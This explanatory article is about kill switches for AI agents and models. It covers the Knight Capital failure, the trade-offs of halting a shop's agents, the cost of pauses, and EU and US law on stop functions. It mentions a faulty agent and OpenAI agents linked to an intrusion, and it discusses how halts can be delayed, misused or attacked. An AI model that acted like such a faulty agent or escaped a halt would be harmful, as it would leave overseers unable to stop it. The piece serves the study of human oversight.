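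Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off an old program that could no longer check whether a customer's order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. Knight's system made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither stopped the trading. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure.

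Staff then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused the old program to start on those servers too. Halting all trading first would have interrupted legitimate orders but given staff time to find the faulty server.

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so at that rate even a stop that took 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million. After stopping, Knight still had to undo its positions. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

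### The case against broad halts

A broad halt can cause the kind of damage it is meant to prevent. If one of the shop's agents is repairing the checkout when the engineer halts them all, the shop may lose up to $8,000 in sales for each extra hour the checkout is down, based on the earlier sales figures.

It will probably also leave something half done. Suppose each of the 60 agents spends 5% of its time between two actions that belong together, such as stopping a service and restarting it. If the agents work independently, a sudden halt catches three of them at such a moment on average, and the chance of catching at least one is

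1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Letting each agent finish its current pair of actions would avoid this but would give the faulty agent more time to act. The shop could halt the agents it suspects immediately and let the rest reach a safe point.

Misuse is another risk, because anyone who can halt every agent can disrupt the whole business. An intruder might do this deliberately by triggering a halt or, if the system fails closed, by attacking the halt system itself. Requiring two people to approve every halt would make misuse harder but might delay an urgent halt at two in the morning. The shop could instead let one engineer halt all agents for an hour and require a second person to extend the halt.

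Operators may also be reluctant to use the switch. Suppose a broad halt costs the shop $2,000 and prevents a $50,000 loss if the alarm is genuine. Halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a genuine alarm is above 2,000/50,000, or 4%. But if every alarm had a 5% chance of being genuine, 19 out of 20 halts would turn out to be unnecessary. An engineer who has to explain each of them to angry colleagues will probably start waiting for more evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps because it makes pausing the expected response to doubt.

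A company that believes its safeguards work has less reason to pause. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as the measures in a 186-page risk report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That condition is reasonable if the company can tell when a measure has failed, but OpenAI's experience in July shows that detecting a failure can take days.

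Pauses are also expensive. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. These costs give companies a reason to narrow their halts and improve their safeguards, but also to delay a halt they need.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Killing a process halfway through a repair might not meet that standard.

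High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. The shop's fault-finding agent would probably not count. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would not have required a stop function for OpenAI's July evaluations. Article 14 sets no maximum time for a halt. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if the organisation has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

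The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In the United States, two bills in Congress differ over who would control an AI kill switch. According to Stan, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works.

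A company can act faster than a government and knows more about its own systems, but it also bears the losses from stopping them. A government official could order a halt that a company was avoiding, but only after learning of the problem. Even OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, so the power to order a shutdown would have been of little use before then.

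Experts cited by Stan also doubt that a single switch would work for large public models. These models run in data centres around the world, and the developer may not control all of them. Engineers also design these data centres to keep the service running when one part fails. A legal duty to have a switch would therefore need to specify which copies of a model the switch must stop and how quickly, and require tests on the systems customers use.
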